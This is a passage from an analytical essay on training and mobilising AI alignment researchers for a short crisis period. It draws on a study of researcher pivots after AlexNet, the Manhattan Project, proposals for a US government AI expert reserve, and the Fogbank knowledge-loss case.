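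Running alignment experiments is also fairly close to machine learning work. Judging which experiments to trust is much further from it, and the penalty for moving into that work is likely to be larger.

In a fast-changing field, staying close to one's old work can be a bigger handicap than moving away from it. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, which began with the success of the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012. They scored how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2012, each additional 10 points of similarity was associated with a fall of 1.8 percentile points in how often the work was cited, and with about 0.28 more papers a year.

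On these figures, a researcher who moved 30 points further from their old work would write about 0.8 fewer papers a year and rank about 5 percentile points higher for citations. At crunch time the lost output probably matters more, because there is no time to wait for the citations. These figures are averages from an observational study, and people who chose to change direction may have differed from those who didn't in ways Bao and colleagues couldn't measure.

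Researchers who did not change direction after AlexNet faced almost no citation penalty from 2013 to 2015, and the penalty grew only later. If old expertise kept its value for those three years, experienced alignment researchers should still be useful throughout a one-year crunch time, even if automation changes how people do the research. But AI research moves faster now, so their skills could become outdated sooner. The most productive researchers and the older, larger teams were the slowest to change direction after 2012, so the most experienced people may also be the most likely to teach outdated methods.

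Reassigning engineers would still make sense with a large penalty, because there are so many of them. Suppose a company moves 300 engineers to alignment research at the start of a twelve-month crunch time. They spend three months learning and then do half as much useful work as a trained alignment researcher. Each contributes the equivalent of 4.5 months of a trained researcher's work, for a total of 1,350 months, or about what 113 trained researchers would do in a year. No fellowship could supply that many trained researchers to one company at short notice.

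But someone has to tell the 300 engineers what to work on. Even in teams of 18, the largest alignment team size Kidd mentioned, they would need 17 leaders who understand the subject. If the company has only five such leaders, they can direct 90 engineers, who account for 405 months of the total. The other 210 might spend the year improving scores on tests that measure the wrong thing. On these invented numbers, one more capable leader adds 81 months of well-directed research, far more than one more trained researcher adds alone. Few people could lead a team straight after a year's training, which is a reason to train some people several years before crunch time.

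### Whom the Manhattan Project gathered

The Manhattan Project is a natural example of mobilising experts at the last minute. According to the official history, quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983), difficulties had convinced those involved by October 1942 that they needed a new project. Even the early calculations had suffered because the scientists worked in different places. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, 33 months after that October.

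Most of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders were already experts. Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi had been leading physicists well before the war. In April 1943, Robert Serber brought new arrivals at Los Alamos up to date on bomb design in five lectures. This could be enough only because much of the audience had spent years learning physics. The project taught technicians and soldiers specific jobs, but it relied on physicists whom universities had trained for other reasons, and it had no time to train another such group.

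The Manhattan Project counts against the strongest form of premise 3. In 1942 nobody had designed an atomic bomb, and people from neighbouring subjects learned to do it in under three years. Alignment could similarly recruit from the many thousands of people who work in machine learning, and universities and companies will keep training such people whether or not anyone funds alignment fellowships. If dangerous AI were three years away and governments were willing to pay, gathering the best of these people in one place might achieve more than expanding the fellowships.

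However, the physicists at Los Alamos could test their work by exploding a bomb in the desert, whereas alignment researchers have no such test for the systems that worry them most. The project also took nearly three times as long as the twelve months that Cotra expects. With so little time, the best people to recruit are those who need no more training than the equivalent of Serber's lectures.

### Calling experts into government

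Some of those people may have to work for a government, which would need its own advice if an AI system escaped control or somebody stole one. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI considers how the United States could bring in outside experts within days or weeks. It thinks AI could plausibly play a decisive part in a national security crisis within two to five years. It also thinks most of the relevant experts work outside government, and that hiring hundreds of them permanently would cost too much.

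The Institute sorts the expertise into eight categories:

- foundational research and safety engineering
- model evaluation and red-teaming
- multi-agent interactions and safety
- engineering and hardware implementation
- adversarial defence
- application-layer security (protecting the software built around a model)
- data integrity and forensics
- systems safety and risk governance

Alignment training prepares people well for the first two and perhaps the third. Much of the rest is closer to computer security, so a government that recruited only from alignment fellowships would miss many of the people it needed.

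Of the existing ways to hire outsiders, the Institute finds three promising, and each has a serious gap:

| Route | What it offers | Obstacle in an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
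| Schedule A appointment | A wider range of work | No cost-sharing, so many experts would take a large pay cut |

All three routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance also usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take six months to over a year. Only citizens can get these clearances, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts in the country. Past drug use can disqualify others or put them off applying. People with shares in an AI company may have to sell them to take a job that lasts a few weeks, and rules on what work they do afterwards could restrict their careers for much longer.

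In a twelve-month crunch time, an expert whose hiring and clearance take six months has six months left to help, and one whose clearance takes a year has none. The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps whose members would get clearances in advance, train together regularly and have job protections like those of military reservists. If the government could call them up in two weeks, each would have about eleven and a half months to help, a gain of five and a half months over the six-month case, without the mentor time that training a newcomer takes. The reserve looks like good value, although it would have running costs and its members would have to keep their skills current.

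A reserve can only call on existing experts, and the companies would want the same people at the same time. The Institute expects employers to resist lending staff in a crisis, when they are most valuable. If a reserve took 100 of the roughly 620 people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, it would remove nearly one in six from their usual work. It would do less harm if it drew on people who don't work for the AI companies. There may be many of them, since fellowships produce far more graduates than there are new jobs. A trained person who never gets an overseer's position could still be useful as a reservist, a benefit that the illustrative model doesn't include.

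### How far these cases apply to alignment

The universities and weapons laboratories had accumulated decades of settled know-how, and alignment research has much less to lose. Some of its practical skills concern models that nobody will use in five years, and losing those skills through a pause in training researchers would do no harm. But very few people hold the field's know-how. On some questions, only two or three may have worked for long enough to know what goes wrong, and losing them could do more damage than losing the same share of staff would in physics.

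AI could also make lost skills much easier to rebuild. The Fogbank case is an early hint of this. In 2000, computer simulations weren't good enough to show conclusively that a substitute would behave just like the original. By 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to reconsider using one, although waiting had also delayed its work by a year.

Records are improving too. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now has a division that preserves weapons knowledge and finds new ways to teach it. AI research can leave far more complete records than a chemical plant could in the 1980s, because a company can store every command an agent runs and every result it gets. These logs would include details whose importance nobody had noticed at the time. If the Fogbank workers had left such a log, an AI might have compared the old batches with the new ones and found the missing impurity within days.

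The comparison would have worked because NNSA could tell a good batch from a bad one. Results can also be checked for crisp skills in alignment, such as getting a training run to converge, so a field could reasonably let those skills lapse and expect to recover them later with AI's help. It is harder to know whether a fuzzy skill has been recovered. A new generation might learn from an AI how to judge safety assessments and pick up a systematic mistake in the process. If no experienced people were left to disagree, the mistake could go unnoticed until a company relied on it.

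A field that expects AI to do most of its research could therefore keep a small group in practice, much as NNSA meant to use its pilot plant. The group would do some research by hand and occasionally check whether newcomers taught by AI reach the same judgements and, if they don't, find out why. This would be cheap compared with a full training programme, but it would need funding that other projects couldn't take, since NNSA stopped paying for the pilot plant as soon as it needed the money for other weapons.
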